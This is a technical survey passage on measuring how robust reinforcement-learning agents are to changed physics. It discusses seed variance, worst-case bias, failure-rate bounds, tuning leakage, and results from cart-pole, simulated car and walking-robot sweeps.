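Chance affects a measured return through the seed, the starting state and random events during the episode, such as a policy picking its actions partly at random.

Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, measured these effects separately for 60 agents that search a small grid world for a ball. The study trained two kinds of network with 30 seeds each, then replayed every trained agent three more times on the same maps. The physics never changes in this task, but the formula for the error carries over to a sweep if starting states take the place of maps:

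variance of the average return = V_seed / n + V_pair / (n k) + V_event / (n k r) + V_start / k.

Here n is the number of seeds, k the number of starting states and r the number of episodes from each starting state. V_seed measures how much the policies from different seeds really differ, and V_event measures the variation caused by random events within episodes. V_start is large if some starting states are hard for every policy, and V_pair is large if particular policies do badly from particular starting states. The V_start term cancels when a tester compares agents on the same list of starting states.

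Running more episodes increases k and r, which shrinks every term except V_seed / n. Suppose policies from different seeds differ with a standard deviation of 60 points, and the episodes of any one policy vary with a standard deviation of 100, starting states included. With three seeds and 20 episodes each, the standard error (the typical error of the average) is

√(60²/3 + 100²/60) = 37 points.

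Running 2,000 episodes per policy lowers it only to 35, but spreading the original 60 episodes over 30 policies, two episodes each, lowers it to 17.

Whether a tester needs many training seeds depends on the claim. An engineer installing one particular policy only needs to know how that policy behaves, which she can learn by running more episodes. A claim that one training method is more robust than another concerns all the policies the methods might produce, and each training run produces only one, so supporting it takes many seeds. *TANDEM* (2026), which compares training methods for teams of agents, trains one policy per method, tests the policies on 100 unseen worlds, and limits its conclusions to those policies.

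*SoK* (2026), a review of 66 papers on deep reinforcement learning for cybersecurity, found no discussion of multiple training runs or variance in 38 of them. It recommends at least five runs, and 20 or 50 for stronger claims. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) settled on ten seeds for *CRAX*, a set of safety tasks, after finding that their confidence intervals narrowed quickly up to five seeds and slowly after that. This matches the standard formula, which gives a 95% interval for the mean that extends about 2.5 standard deviations to each side with three seeds, 1.2 with five and 0.7 with ten.

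Treating all episodes as independent makes an interval too narrow. Ghosh and colleagues plot 95% intervals "computed across seeds and episodes". If they pooled the 60 episodes from their three seeds as though each came from a different policy, the intervals understate the uncertainty about the method. In the example above, pooling would give a standard error of about 14 points instead of 37.

### When policies agree at the nominal setting

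To measure degradation, a tester should subtract each policy's return at the perturbed setting from its return at the nominal setting. This removes any difference between policies that is the same at both settings, but not differences in how much the change affects their returns.

Suppose three cart-pole policies all score 500 at the default pole length, and 480, 470 and 100 at double the length. The average loss is 150, but the standard 95% interval runs from −388 to 688. Much of that range is impossible because a policy with a perfect score can't improve or lose more than 500. The tester should report the three losses of 20, 30 and 400, which are more informative than the interval. Running another 10,000 episodes would measure each loss more precisely, but wouldn't show whether a fourth policy would have a small loss like the first two or a large one like the third. The scores at the default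 length didn't predict this variation because the cap of 500 hid any difference between the policies.

Even when many seeds all succeed, the true success rate remains somewhat uncertain. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) trains 50 seeds per method and calculates that, if all 50 succeed, the probability that a new seed succeeds could still be as low as 92.9%. By the same formula, if three out of three succeed, that probability could be as low as 44%.

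### The lowest of many noisy returns

The lowest measured return on a grid can fall well below the true minimum. Suppose an agent's true expected return is 400 at all 20 settings on the grid, and each measured average has an independent standard error of 20. The expected value of the lowest measured average is then about 363, so chance alone produces an apparent loss of about 37 points.

The bias grows with the size of the grid and with the noise. With 1,000 settings, the expected minimum is about 335, so a finer grid makes the same agent look less robust. With 20 settings and a standard error of 40, it is about 325. An agent whose returns vary more from episode to episode will therefore appear to have a lower worst-case return, even if its expected return is the same at every setting.

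The result also depends on whether a tester averages across policies before or after finding the minimum. In RRLS, Zouitine and colleagues use five episodes per setting and ten policies per method. With those numbers, a grid of 1,000 equally good settings and a standard deviation of 100 between episodes, each policy's lowest average will be about 145 points too low. Averaging the ten policies at each setting before finding the minimum reduces the error to about 46 points, but it also changes what is measured. If one policy fails with short poles and another with long ones, averaging first dilutes both failures, whereas finding each policy's minimum first counts them in full.

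These figures apply when all settings are equally good, which is when the bias is largest. If one setting's true average is 100 points below the rest and the standard error is 20, that setting will nearly always have the lowest measured average, and the bias almost disappears.

The remedy is to run fresh episodes at the setting with the lowest average and report only the new average. In the first example this gives 400 on average, because the new episodes played no part in choosing the setting. The sweep may still have picked the wrong setting, in which case the true minimum is lower than the new average. Remeasuring the five or ten lowest-scoring settings, with many more episodes than in the sweep, makes this error less likely. If the claim is about a training method, the new measurement also needs newly trained policies.

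### How little a few clean episodes prove

A policy that never fails in 20 episodes could still fail fairly often. If it fails with probability p, the chance of 20 clean episodes in a row is (1 − p)²⁰. This falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 0.14,

so the test rules out failure rates above about 14% at 95% confidence, but not lower ones. If a failed cart-pole episode scores close to zero, 20 perfect scores are compatible with an expected return of about 430. It takes 59 clean episodes to bring the limit below 5%.

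The usual confidence interval, based on the normal distribution, has zero width when there are no failures, so *CORE-RL* uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is calculated from the exact probabilities of each number of failures. *CORE-RL* also calculates how many episodes a tester needs to show, at 90% confidence, that a policy fails at most 5% of the time. The tester needs 45 episodes if there are no failures, 77 if there is one, 306 if there are ten, and 2,275 if there are 100. A policy whose failure rate is close to the 5% limit therefore needs far more testing than one that almost never fails.

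Each setting added to a sweep makes it more likely that at least one result is misleading by chance. If a tester calculates nine independent bounds, each with a 10% chance of being too low, there is a 61% chance that at least one is too low. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of tests. With nine settings, each bound then needs 98.9% confidence, and all nine hold together with at least 90% confidence. This raises the number of clean episodes needed per setting from 45 to 88. For 1,000 settings it would be 180, so the correction itself remains practical even on a large grid.

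### Four policies for a simulated car

CORE-RL is meant for a buyer who can't look inside the trained policy they receive. In its car task, an episode fails if the car doesn't complete the task or if its cost for unsafe behaviour exceeds 100. The test multiplies mass and friction each by 0.75, 1 or 1.25, which gives nine settings including the nominal one. A policy passes a setting if, after 10,000 episodes, the corrected upper bound on its failure rate is no higher than 5%.

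Two of the four policies come from PPO and TRPO. The other two come from "Lagrangian" versions of these algorithms, which also train the agent to keep its cost below a limit.

| Policy | Failures at the nominal setting | Lowest of the nine settings | Highest of the nine settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 19.9% | 18.2% | 21.6% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 14.5% | 10.8% | 18.1% |
| TRPO | 20.1% | 17.4% | 21.9% |
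| TRPO-Lagrangian | 4.8% | 4.6% | 5.3% |

All 36 verdicts are "fail", including those for all four policies at the nominal setting, so the verdicts alone don't show that the new physics broke the policies. PPO fails in about a fifth of its episodes whatever the mass and friction. It completes the task in almost every episode but fails because it exceeds the cost limit, which its training did not include.

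The uniform verdicts also hide some real degradation. With 10,000 episodes, the standard error of a 20% failure rate is only 0.4 percentage points, so even small changes are detectable. When friction drops by a quarter and the mass stays the same, PPO-Lagrangian's failure rate rises from 14.5% to 18.0%, far more than chance would explain. When friction rises by a quarter, the rate falls to 11.1%, mainly because the car completes the task more often. PPO's failure rate instead rises at the higher friction, from 19.9% to 21.6%. Detecting these changes requires comparing each rate with the nominal rate, because comparing it with a fixed limit shows only whether the policy is acceptable.

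#### Verdicts near the limit

TRPO-Lagrangian's failure rate was below 5% at eight of the nine settings, but it failed the test at all nine because the upper bounds were between 5.1% and 5.8%. With nine settings and 10,000 episodes at each, a policy passes a test only if it fails in no more than about 450 episodes. A policy with a true failure rate of 4.6% will pass any single test about one time in three.

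Another CORE-RL test draws the physical constants at random for each episode and increases the variation in steps. TRPO-Lagrangian failed with no variation and at level 0.10, passed at 0.25, and failed again at 0.50. Its failure rate was 4.59% with no variation and 4.31% at 0.25, a difference of about one standard error. The pass is therefore no evidence that the policy handles variable physics better than constant physics, although CORE-RL takes the results as a sign of some tolerance of randomised physics.

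Reveron-Fonseca found a similar weakness in a yes-or-no verdict on whether an agent had learned its task. Evaluation noise made up 76% of the variance in that verdict. About ten seeds per method would be enough to detect a 10-point difference in final success rates, but the verdict would need about a hundred. A tester who reports pass or fail should therefore also report the failure rate and its bound.

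A failure rate can also miss a loss of return. When CORE-RL delayed the car's actions by five steps, TRPO-Lagrangian passed with a failure rate of 4.2%, but its average reward dropped from 23.4 to 18.6. CORE-RL does calculate a lower bound for the average reward, using Hoeffding's inequality:

lower bound = average − (b − a) √( ln(1/δ) / (2N) ),

where a and b are the lowest and highest possible returns, N is the number of episodes and δ is the permitted error. For the car without a delay, the average is 23.4 and the bound for nine settings is −277. The formula knows nothing about the returns except their possible range, and the published figures imply a range of 20,000 points. On the cart-pole, where returns lie between 0 and 500, the same formula would put the bound only 7.5 points below the average.

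CORE-RL trained only one policy with each of the four algorithms, always with seed 0. The 10,000 episodes therefore show precisely how these four policies behave, but provide little evidence about the algorithms. They are enough for a buyer deciding whether to accept a particular policy, but not for a researcher who wants to know whether Lagrangian training generally makes policies more robust.

### Tuning on the test

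If a researcher chooses hyperparameters by comparing candidates on the perturbed settings, then reports the best candidate's returns on those same settings, the reported returns tend to be too high. The highest of several noisy averages is biased upward, just as the lowest is biased downward. If three candidates are equally good and each average has an independent standard error of 30, the one with the highest average will look about 25 points better than it is, on average. With 18 candidates, the figure is about 55. The chosen hyperparameters may also suit only that particular change in the physics.

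Ghosh and colleagues' robust method, RFL-TV, has a slack parameter that controls how strictly training enforces one of its constraints. They tried three values and reported the best one for each kind of perturbation. The best value was 0 when random actions replaced some of the agent's own, and 0.5 when the strength of the push or the length of the pole changed. The method also has a radius, which sets how large a change in the physics the agent is trained to handle. They say they chose the radius by its performance at the nominal setting, but it also varies with the perturbation, from 0.6 for random actions to 0.5 for the other two. This could be consistent with their account if the best radius at the nominal setting depends on the slack.

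The choice of slack undermines any claim that a single RFL-TV agent withstood all three kinds of perturbation, and a user who doesn't know which change is coming couldn't have picked the slack this way. The choice also makes the size of the advantage over ordinary agents uncertain, especially where the gap is small and there are only three seeds.

None of the agents trained on the perturbed physics. The researchers used the same slack and radius for the push-strength and pole-length results, and didn't choose new values for each length. The experiment therefore still suggests that one configuration of the method can cope with a range of pole lengths and weaker pushes, although finding that configuration took some knowledge of the test.

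Choosing when to stop training can have the same effect. Mráz and Biedenkapp saw performance on long poles peak early in training. A researcher who kept the policy from that peak would be tuning on those poles and could no longer use them as an independent test.

### Separate tuning and test settings

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a two-stage procedure in which researchers first choose hyperparameters and then compare algorithms. The checklist in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (2023) covers whether researchers tuned only on training settings, gave each method the same tuning budget and reported results on different seeds from those used for tuning. It recommends at least five tuning seeds. Using fewer makes the choice of hyperparameters unreliable. In simulated experiments, *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark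 for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that conclusions varied even more when researchers picked hyperparameters with only three seeds.

In a sweep, the tuning settings need to differ from the test settings in physical effect as well as in value. Tuning at 1.5 times the default pole length and testing at 1.55 times barely separates them. Tuning with weaker pushes and testing with heavier carts has the same problem, because these two changes have nearly the same effect on the cart-pole. Tuning on pole length and testing on cart mass separates them better.

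Tuning only at the nominal setting is the strictest choice, but it may not work on the cart-pole, where many configurations score 500 and the tester has no basis for choosing between them. If an engineer knows the range of masses her machine will encounter, tuning within that range is reasonable. The final test should then use settings in that range that she didn't use for tuning, and the result isn't evidence about changes outside the range.

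A protocol for comparing two methods could look like this:

1. Before training, write down the test grid, the measure of degradation, the number of seeds and the rule for choosing hyperparameters.
2. Give both methods the same number of tuning runs, and look only at the tuning settings.
3. Choose one configuration per method and keep it for every test setting.
4. Train new policies with seeds that played no part in the tuning, then freeze them.
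5. Run the test grid once, with the same starting states for every policy, and save the return of every episode.
6. Measure the apparent worst settings again with fresh episodes.

To keep tuning from influencing the test, Reveron-Fonseca set aside 64 new maps, chosen without running any agent on them, and opened them only once, after fixing the analysis. The study labelled as exploratory the comparisons added after an early look at the results. A tester can treat physical settings in the same way. If the test results prompt a change to the method, the next test needs new settings.

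Proper tuning can take more training runs than the final experiment. Ghosh and colleagues' candidate values make 18 combinations of radius and slack, so tuning with five seeds for each would take 90 runs, while a final test with ten seeds would take ten. This is practical on the cart-pole, where each run lasts 500 episodes. For a walking robot that needs millions of steps per run, the tester may have to try fewer combinations, and should give the competing methods the same reduced number of tuning runs.

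## What cart-pole sweeps have found

In Ghosh and colleagues' test, the agent that stayed near 500 at every pole length was trained with RFL-TV, a method they published in December 2025. They trained all their agents with the default push of 10 N and also tested them with weaker pushes, from 80% of the default down to zero. Every agent scored lower with the weaker pushes. At 20% to 60% of the default, RFL-TV averaged roughly 150 to 400 and DQN stayed below about 260. GOLF, a method that explores by acting on its most optimistic predictions, mostly scored between 60 and 380.

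The physics helps to explain why weak pushes hurt performance more than long poles did. A longer pole falls more slowly, while a weaker push leaves the speed of the fall unchanged and lowers the angle at which the push can balance gravity, from 43° to 10.5° at 2 N. With no push, the pole falls after about 40 steps on average whatever the agent does, so results at that setting can't be used to compare policies.

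### How RFL-TV plans for the worst transition

A DQN-style agent learns by moving its predictions towards a target. After a step that earns reward r and leads to state s′, the target is

r + γ v(s′),

where v(s′) is the highest return that the network predicts for any action in s′, and γ, here 0.99, gives later rewards slightly less weight.

In the theory behind RFL-TV, an imaginary opponent may change the odds of the next states before the agent computes this target. The opponent has a budget σ, which is the share of the probability that it may move from some next states to others. Statisticians call this share the total variation distance, hence the "TV". The target becomes

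r + γ × (the lowest average of v(s′) that the opponent can bring about).

Suppose a push keeps the pole up 90% of the time, with a predicted future return of 90, and drops it 10% of the time, with a future return of 0. The ordinary average is 0.9 × 90 = 81. With σ = 0.2, the opponent moves 20 percentage points of probability from the good outcome to the bad one, and the average falls to 0.7 × 90 = 63.

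Searching through every possible change of odds would take too long. A standard result from optimisation replaces the search with the choice of a single number g for each state and action:

worst average = highest value, over all g, of (1 − σ) g − E[ max(g − v(s′), 0) ].

In the example the best g is 90, and the formula again gives 63. The average E uses only the nominal physics, so the agent can estimate it from ordinary experience and never has to meet a changed cart-pole. A separate "dual" network learns g. Each update then has four steps:

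1. Draw 256 stored transitions from the default cart-pole.
2. Predict v(s′) for each one, using the lower of two networks' predictions to avoid overestimates.
3. Adjust the dual network.
4. Compute the targets with the new g, and adjust both prediction networks towards them.

### Whether worst-case planning explains the flat curve

The algorithm that Ghosh and colleagues print for the cart-pole doesn't quite follow this formula. It defines a correction

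c = max(g − v(s′), 0) − (1 − σ) g

and sets the target to r + γ(v(s′) + c), where the theory would give r − γc. Step 3 trains the dual network to bring c close to zero, and if c is zero, the target is the ordinary one. In the pole-length and push tests, training tolerated any c between −0.5 and 0.5 without penalty. If the program matches the printed version, RFL-TV's targets stay close to those of an ordinary agent.

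The theory also covers less than the test does. In the default cart-pole, the state and the push fully determine the next state. If the pole is even 1% longer, the same push leads to a different next state, so all of the probability would have to move to that state. That requires a σ of 1, but RFL-TV used 0.5 for this test, so a longer pole is never among the opponent's options. The worst the opponent can do is make the pole fall at random with probability σ at each step, which affects all policies equally. This objective therefore doesn't favor a policy that balances the default pole with a wide safety margin over one that barely balances it.

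One of Ghosh and colleagues' own comparisons supports this. They ran OPROVI-TV, which solves the same worst-case problem exactly but has to store its values in a table. With σ = 0.6, RFL-TV's returns were typically 150% to 300% higher than OPROVI-TV's over most pole lengths. Since no return can exceed 500, OPROVI-TV can't have averaged much more than 200 at those lengths. Its table may have been too coarse, but solving the worst-case problem exactly was evidently not enough to produce high returns.

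However, σ did matter in practice. A version of GOLF with the same dual network but σ = 0 was less robust than RFL-TV. At a typical changed pole length, RFL-TV agents with σ = 0.6 earned 50% to 150% more than those with σ = 0.2. This implies that the agents with σ = 0.2 averaged at most about 330, no better than the ordinary methods at their worst. The flat curve is therefore a result of one particular configuration of RFL-TV, and it is still unclear why that configuration works.

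### Early maps

Mapping a frozen cart-pole policy's performance over two physical constants dates back at least to Di-Castro Shashua and Mannor's *Deep Robust Kalman Filter* (2017). They trained a Double DQN agent with a pole length of 0.5 m and a cart of 1.5 kg, then tested it with lengths from 0.2 to 1.4 m and carts from 0.1 to 7 kg. They used the older 200-step version of the task and counted an episode as a success if it lasted more than 195 steps. After 700 training episodes, the agent did well near the values it was trained on and poorly at more extreme ones.

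Unlike RFL-TV, their two robust agents train against an opponent that can choose a longer pole. In each training episode, they sample five pole lengths and five cart masses from the tested ranges and use them to compute the states a push could lead to. The target uses the worst of these states. The first agent, RTD-DQN, changes only the target. The second, Deep-RoK, adds a Kalman filter, which tracks how uncertain each of the network's weights is and makes larger changes to the more uncertain ones. RTD-DQN kept a high success rate well away from the nominal setting, and Deep-RoK did so over the largest area.

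Both robust agents were given the tested ranges during training, while Double DQN was given only one setting. The maps therefore show the combined effect of this extra information and the algorithms' use of it. Comparing RTD-DQN with Deep-RoK is fairer because both were given the same information.

Three other early approaches differ mainly in where they introduce the trouble:

- Pattanaik, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, misled the agent about its observations during training. Double DQN trained this way became more tolerant of changed cart-pole parameters, although its training never changed the physics.
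- The 2019 paper *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Reinforcement Learning*, whose robust DQN was too cautious at the nominal length, proposed to reduce that caution by adapting the uncertainty set to what the agent has observed.
- EWoK, a 2023 method by Gadot, Wang and colleagues, simulates bad transitions during training and leaves the learning algorithm itself unchanged, so a user can combine it with any ordinary algorithm.

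RFL-TV later moved the opponent into the update itself and did not need to know the ranges of the physical parameters, but this left a gap between its theory and the test.

### A swing-up controller that tolerated mass but not friction

Some ordinary agents tolerate some large changes in physical parameters. Manrique Escobar, Pappalardo and Guida (2020), in *A Parametric Study of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Control System Applied to the Swing-Up Problem of the Cart-Pole*, trained a DDPG agent on a harder version of the task, in which the pole starts hanging down and the agent must swing it up. The controller coped with changes of up to 90% in the pole's mass and with a cart twice as heavy, but dry friction greatly reduced its performance.

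Dry friction resists motion with a roughly constant force, however slowly the cart moves, and it can hold a stationary cart in place until the push is strong enough. A policy trained without friction may make small corrections near the top that no longer move the cart, whereas a heavier cart still responds to a small push, but less. This may be why friction did more harm than added mass, an effect that a sweep over masses alone can miss. After 39 more training episodes with friction present, the agent had learned to cope with it.

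*Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) tested whether randomised physics would protect a swing-up controller against outside disturbances. Under moderate disturbance, the average return was −1,576 without randomisation and −1,592 with all the model's parameters randomised. It improved to −1,475 when the range of randomisation widened gradually during training. All three controllers reached the upright position in all 100 runs, so randomisation brought no clear benefit.

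### Heat maps from six kinds of agent

Glossop and colleagues compared more kinds of agent than the early studies did. Their cart-pole has a default pole length of 0.5, a pole mass of 0.1 kg and a cart mass of 1 kg, and the agent can choose any force. They measured performance under changed parameters by root-mean-square error, which is the square root of the average squared distance from the goal state. A lower error is better, and unlike a return capped at 500, the error has no obvious upper limit.

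In heat maps of error over pole length and pole mass, five of six agents showed the same three patterns. Pole length affected the error more than pole mass did, short poles were easier than long ones, and scaling both parameters together raised the error less than scaling one alone. The first pattern follows from the equation of motion, since the pole's mass hardly affects the response to a push.

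The third feature is harder to explain. If the pole's length has doubled, doubling its mass as well changes the growth rate only from 2.81 to 2.90 per second, and the effect of a 10 N push only from 7.3 to 7.1. So the two changes barely cancel, and Glossop and colleagues don't give a reason for the lower error. Their next experiment showed that the lower error doesn't mean joint changes are safe.

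### Domain randomisation

Domain randomisation trains an agent on a mixture of settings, using an ordinary algorithm such as PPO and no opponent. An update that helps with light carts but makes the agent drop the pole on heavy ones lowers the average return, so training favours behaviour that works across the range, like the larger k₁ that lets the simple controller handle both light and heavy carts.

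Glossop and colleagues trained PPO at the default setting and with three ranges of randomisation. The first three rows of the table give the training values, and the rest give the errors.

| | Default only | Narrow range | Medium range | Wide range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole length | 0.5 | 0.3–0.7 | 0.1–1.0 | 0.1–3.0 |
| Pole mass (kg) | 0.1 | 0.05–0.2 | 0.01–0.5 | 0.01–2 |
| Cart mass (kg) | 1.0 | 0.7–1.3 | 0.1–2.0 | 0.1–4.0 |
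| Error at the default setting | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Error with parameters × 1.5 | 17.3 | 11.4 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Error with parameters × 8 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 5.1 | 3.6 |
| Error with random taps on the pole | 20.6 | 10.0 | 2.3 | 1.5 |

Multiplying the parameters by 1.5 raised ordinary PPO's error almost a hundredfold. The agent with the widest training range had an error of only 0.18 at the same setting, so the changed physics alone doesn't explain the increase. The simple controller with k₁ = 15 would also fail there, because the heavier cart and pole require a k₁ above 16.2.

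The improvement from the narrow to the medium range coincides with a change from extrapolation to interpolation. At 1.5 times the default, the pole length is 0.75 and the cart weighs 1.5 kg, both outside the narrow range but inside the medium one. The further improvement with the wide range is more surprising, because most of its training settings are further from the test settings. Glossop and colleagues suggest that the extra variety also keeps the network from overfitting to its training settings.

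The wide range slightly reduced accuracy at the default setting (0.28 against 0.18), but it also helped with taps on the pole, which training had not included. Adding random noise in training was much less useful. In a separate experiment, PPO agents trained with noise usually did worse than agents trained without it, even when the test was noisy.

### Adversarial training

Robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL) trains two networks against each other. One controls the cart. The other, the adversary, applies a disturbance, such as a force on the pole, and receives more reward when the first does badly. They take turns learning, each for a number of episodes while the other stays fixed. This could prepare an agent for changed masses because a heavier cart moves like the default cart with an extra force opposing its acceleration.

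A single adversary may converge on one kind of disturbance, and the controller may learn to resist only that kind. RAP therefore trains a population of adversaries and draws from it, so that the controller trains against more varied opponents. In Glossop and colleagues' cart-pole experiments, the RARL adversary tapped the pole, while the RAP adversaries disturbed the controller's actions.

RAP hardly helped with changed parameters. At 1.5 times the default, its error was between 16.9 and 17.6 across four adversary strengths, compared with 17.6 for PPO in the same experiment. RARL with a weak adversary did no better. With the two strongest adversaries, RARL's error fell to 5.8 and 6.3, but these agents also did poorly at the default setting, with errors of 3.0 and 6.8 against PPO's 0.2. The agent with the strongest adversary did slightly better after the change than before it, but it had never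 learned to control the default pole well.

Glossop and colleagues also tested WCPG and RAAC, two methods that maximise the mean of the worst outcomes (CVaR). At 1.5 times the default, WCPG's error was 5.7 when it maximised the mean of the worst 10% of outcomes and 6.9 when it maximised the ordinary average, both far below PPO's 17.7. Most of its advantage over PPO therefore didn't come from focusing on the worst outcomes, and may have come from SAC, the algorithm WCPG is built on. RAAC never learned the task reliably, and its lower error after the change, 4.7 against 6.2 at its best configuration, has the same weakness as RARL's.

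### Why a larger change can produce a smaller error

Ordinary PPO's error was 17.3 when the parameters were multiplied by 1.5, but only 6.9 when they were multiplied by 8. Glossop and colleagues don't explain the difference.

The most likely explanation is that the larger system fails more slowly. At 8 times the default, a given force accelerates the cart less than a fifth as much as at 1.5 times, and the pole takes about 2.3 times as long to fall. If both agents lose control and the episodes last equally long, the heavier cart travels less far from its goal and its pole spends less time far from upright. An error of 17 suggests that something travelled far, because a nearly upright pole on a short track can't produce an error that large.

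Another possibility is that some episodes ended early. In *Benchmarking Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Approaches using safe-control-gym* (2022), Glossop reports that SAC scored higher than PPO under a strong, sustained push because SAC failed quickly and the score was an average per step. She was testing disturbances with a different measure, but failing early can also make a per-step error look better. This would explain the result only if episodes at 8 times the default ended sooner, and the slower fall makes that less likely.

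Recording the length of each episode and the moment of failure would help decide between the two. In either case, the agent is no more robust at 8 times the default than at 1.5 times. At 8 times, its error is still almost 40 times its error at the default setting, and no agent in the experiment controlled that system well.

### The sweeps of 2026

*Taming the Adversary* (Lee and Lee, 2026) reports the most carefully repeated of these sweeps, with 20 seeds per method. Its version of Inverted Pendulum lasts 100 steps whether or not the pole falls, and the agent receives a penalty for lean, distance from the centre and force. Lee and Lee multiplied the pole's mass by 0.25 to 4 and the cart's mass by 0.5 to 2, giving 15 settings, and ran 100 episodes per seed at each. A separate test applied a constant sideways force to the pole. The table gives the average penalty, so lower is better.

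| Training method | Nominal setting | Worst of the 15 settings | Strongest constant force |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 0.61 | 19.4 | 28.8 |
| DDPG with domain randomisation | 0.78 | 11.8 | 53.6 |
| DDPG with random forces | 1.45 | 39.2 | 41.0 |
| RARL | 0.59 | 21.9 | 28.5 |
| CoDRA | 1.91 | 16.7 | 34.1 |

Domain randomisation, with training ranges that covered the whole grid, again did best on changed masses and reduced performance only slightly at the nominal setting. But it nearly doubled the cost under a constant force, whereas in Glossop and colleagues' experiment it had made taps on the pole less harmful. RARL performed about as well as ordinary DDPG in every column and gave no protection against changed masses.

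Results varied widely between seeds. With the pole's mass at 0.25 times the default and the cart's at double, DDPG's cost averaged 10.4 with a standard deviation of 15.9, so some policies must have coped well while others failed badly. That setting was the worst for CoDRA, and a light pole was the hardest case for most methods. The difficulty with light poles is surprising, because the pole's mass matters little in Gymnasium's cart-pole. One possible reason is that Lee and Lee's hinge has damping, a resistance that grows with speed. The same damping affects a lighter pole's motion more. Lee and Lee didn't test this explanation.

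CoDRA is Lee and Lee's own method. It restrains the adversary by scoring it on the cost it causes relative to the squared force it uses, so a stronger force improves the score only if the cost rises faster than the squared force. On the single pendulum, CoDRA was no better than simpler methods. On a cart with two linked poles, where a fall ends the episode, it had the lowest cost at eight of nine mass settings. With a light lower pole and a heavy upper one, however, its cost was 6.2, against 1.7 for the best method at that setting. Averaged over the whole grid, its lead over training with random forces could have been due to chance.

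Mráz and Biedenkapp tested PPO at 16 pole lengths, with ten seeds and 30 episodes per length. Agents trained with one fixed length per episode had an average score of 410 across all the lengths, excluding the highest and lowest quarters of the seeds. When the length also changed during training episodes, the best schedule of changes raised the average to 463, although every test episode still used a fixed length. The true gain is probably somewhat smaller, because they chose the best of many schedules by its score on the test lengths.

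They expected the changing lengths to help by showing the agent more of the possible states. To check, they divided the states into 20,736 cells and counted how many each agent visited. Agents visited between 6.5% and 6.8% of the cells under every schedule, with no significant difference. The agents evidently learned something different from much the same states, possibly because a changing length makes it harder to specialise in one response.

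Two other 2026 studies trained over a range of physical parameters from the start. In *Learning When to Act*, varying the mass by up to 40% in training removed the controller's sensitivity to changes of 30%, with negligible loss of nominal performance. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues trained PPO with pole masses from 0.05 to 0.2 and lengths from 0.25 to 0.75, and let an adversary shift this distribution instead of applying forces. Their method, ICNN-DRO, balanced the pole longest in every test variant, with the largest gains on heavy, short and high-gravity cart-poles outside the training range.

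### Which patterns recur and which depend on the algorithm

The most consistent result is that agents do better on changed physics when their training range includes it. Studies found this with value-based agents in 2017, PPO in 2022, and DDPG in 2026, with little or no loss at the nominal setting. It is much less certain that the benefit extends to other kinds of change, because tests with outside forces gave opposite results.

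Ordinary agents usually lose performance when the pole gets much longer or the push gets weaker, but the size of the loss varies widely. Ghosh and colleagues' best ordinary agents kept at least two thirds of the maximum return at double the pole length, while Glossop and colleagues' PPO agent lost control when the parameters grew by half. These results are compatible because the tests differed. Glossop and colleagues also made the cart heavier, and they measured error, which could keep growing after a failure, whereas Ghosh and colleagues measured return, which can't fall below zero. Neither result is a general measure of how fragile ordinary agents are.

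Sweeps repeatedly find that pole mass has little effect where the physics predicts this, but Lee and Lee's results with light poles show that the effect depends on the simulator. The effect of pole length depends on the task and the training, and the time step, the track and the tested range can also change it. Glossop and colleagues found short poles easier, contrary to Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues' classification.

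Adversarial training has produced the least consistent results. RARL went from providing no benefit to a substantial one as its adversary grew stronger, but the agents that benefited controlled the default pole poorly. In Lee and Lee's test, RARL kept its nominal performance but did not become more tolerant of changed masses. How strong the adversary is and how it interferes therefore matter at least as much as whether to use one.

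## What sweeps over walking robots and other tasks have found

Walking robots are harder to analyse than the cart-pole. They have several joints, and their feet keep making and losing contact with the ground, so nobody can work out by hand the torso mass at which a given policy will fall over. Physics allows only rough predictions. For example, the same motor torque throws a lighter torso higher, and floor friction can drop a long way without affecting a foot, then have a large effect once the foot starts to slip. Most of what researchers know about these robots therefore comes from running trained policies.

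### Six tasks and nine ways to pair training with testing

Packer and colleagues published an early broad comparison in 2018, covering the cart-pole, Pendulum, HalfCheetah, Hopper, MountainCar and Acrobot. In MountainCar the agent has to get a car to the top of a hill, and in Acrobot it has to swing the tip of a two-link arm above a bar. On the two walking robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, they varied the motor strength, torso density and joint friction. In Hopper's random version, for example, the motor strength varies by up to 20% either way and the density by up to 25%.

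An agent can train on the default, random or extreme version of a task and then face any of the three in the test, which makes nine pairs. Packer and colleagues condensed the success rates into three numbers:

- Default is the success rate of agents that train and test on the default version.
- Interpolation is the success rate of agents that train and test on the random version.
- Extrapolation is the geometric mean of three success rates: default agents on the random version, default agents on the extreme version, and random-version agents on the extreme version.

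Each agent trained for 15,000 episodes and then ran 1,000 test episodes. The researchers repeated the experiment five times, including the whole search for hyperparameters. They chose the hyperparameters that gave the most success on the version the agent trained on, so they didn't tune them on the extrapolation tests.

The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over the six tasks. EPOpt and RL² are methods designed for changed physics, each built on A2C or PPO.

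| Method | Network | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | Without memory | 78 | 77 | 64 |
| PPO | Without memory | 78 | 71 | 48 |
| EPOpt-PPO | Without memory | 85 | 85 | 59 |
| EPOpt-A2C | Without memory | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| A2C | With memory | 81 | 72 | 61 |
| PPO | With memory | 27 | 41 | 22 |
| RL²-A2C | With memory | 46 | 46 | 34 |
| RL²-PPO | With memory | 22 | 30 | 21 |

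PPO's success rates of 78% and 71% come from different agents, one trained at a single setting and the other on the whole random range, so the drop doesn't measure how much a frozen policy degrades. Packer and colleagues report that agents trained on the default version usually succeeded much less often on the random version and even less often on the extreme one. But they publish the success rates from these tests only as part of the extrapolation score, which also includes agents trained on varied settings.

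The averages hide large differences between tasks. In the next table, each cell gives interpolation first and extrapolation second, for networks without memory.

| Task | A2C | PPO | EPOpt-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 100 / 94 | 100 / 86 | 99 / 74 |
| MountainCar | 84 / 90 | 84 / 90 | 85 / 87 |
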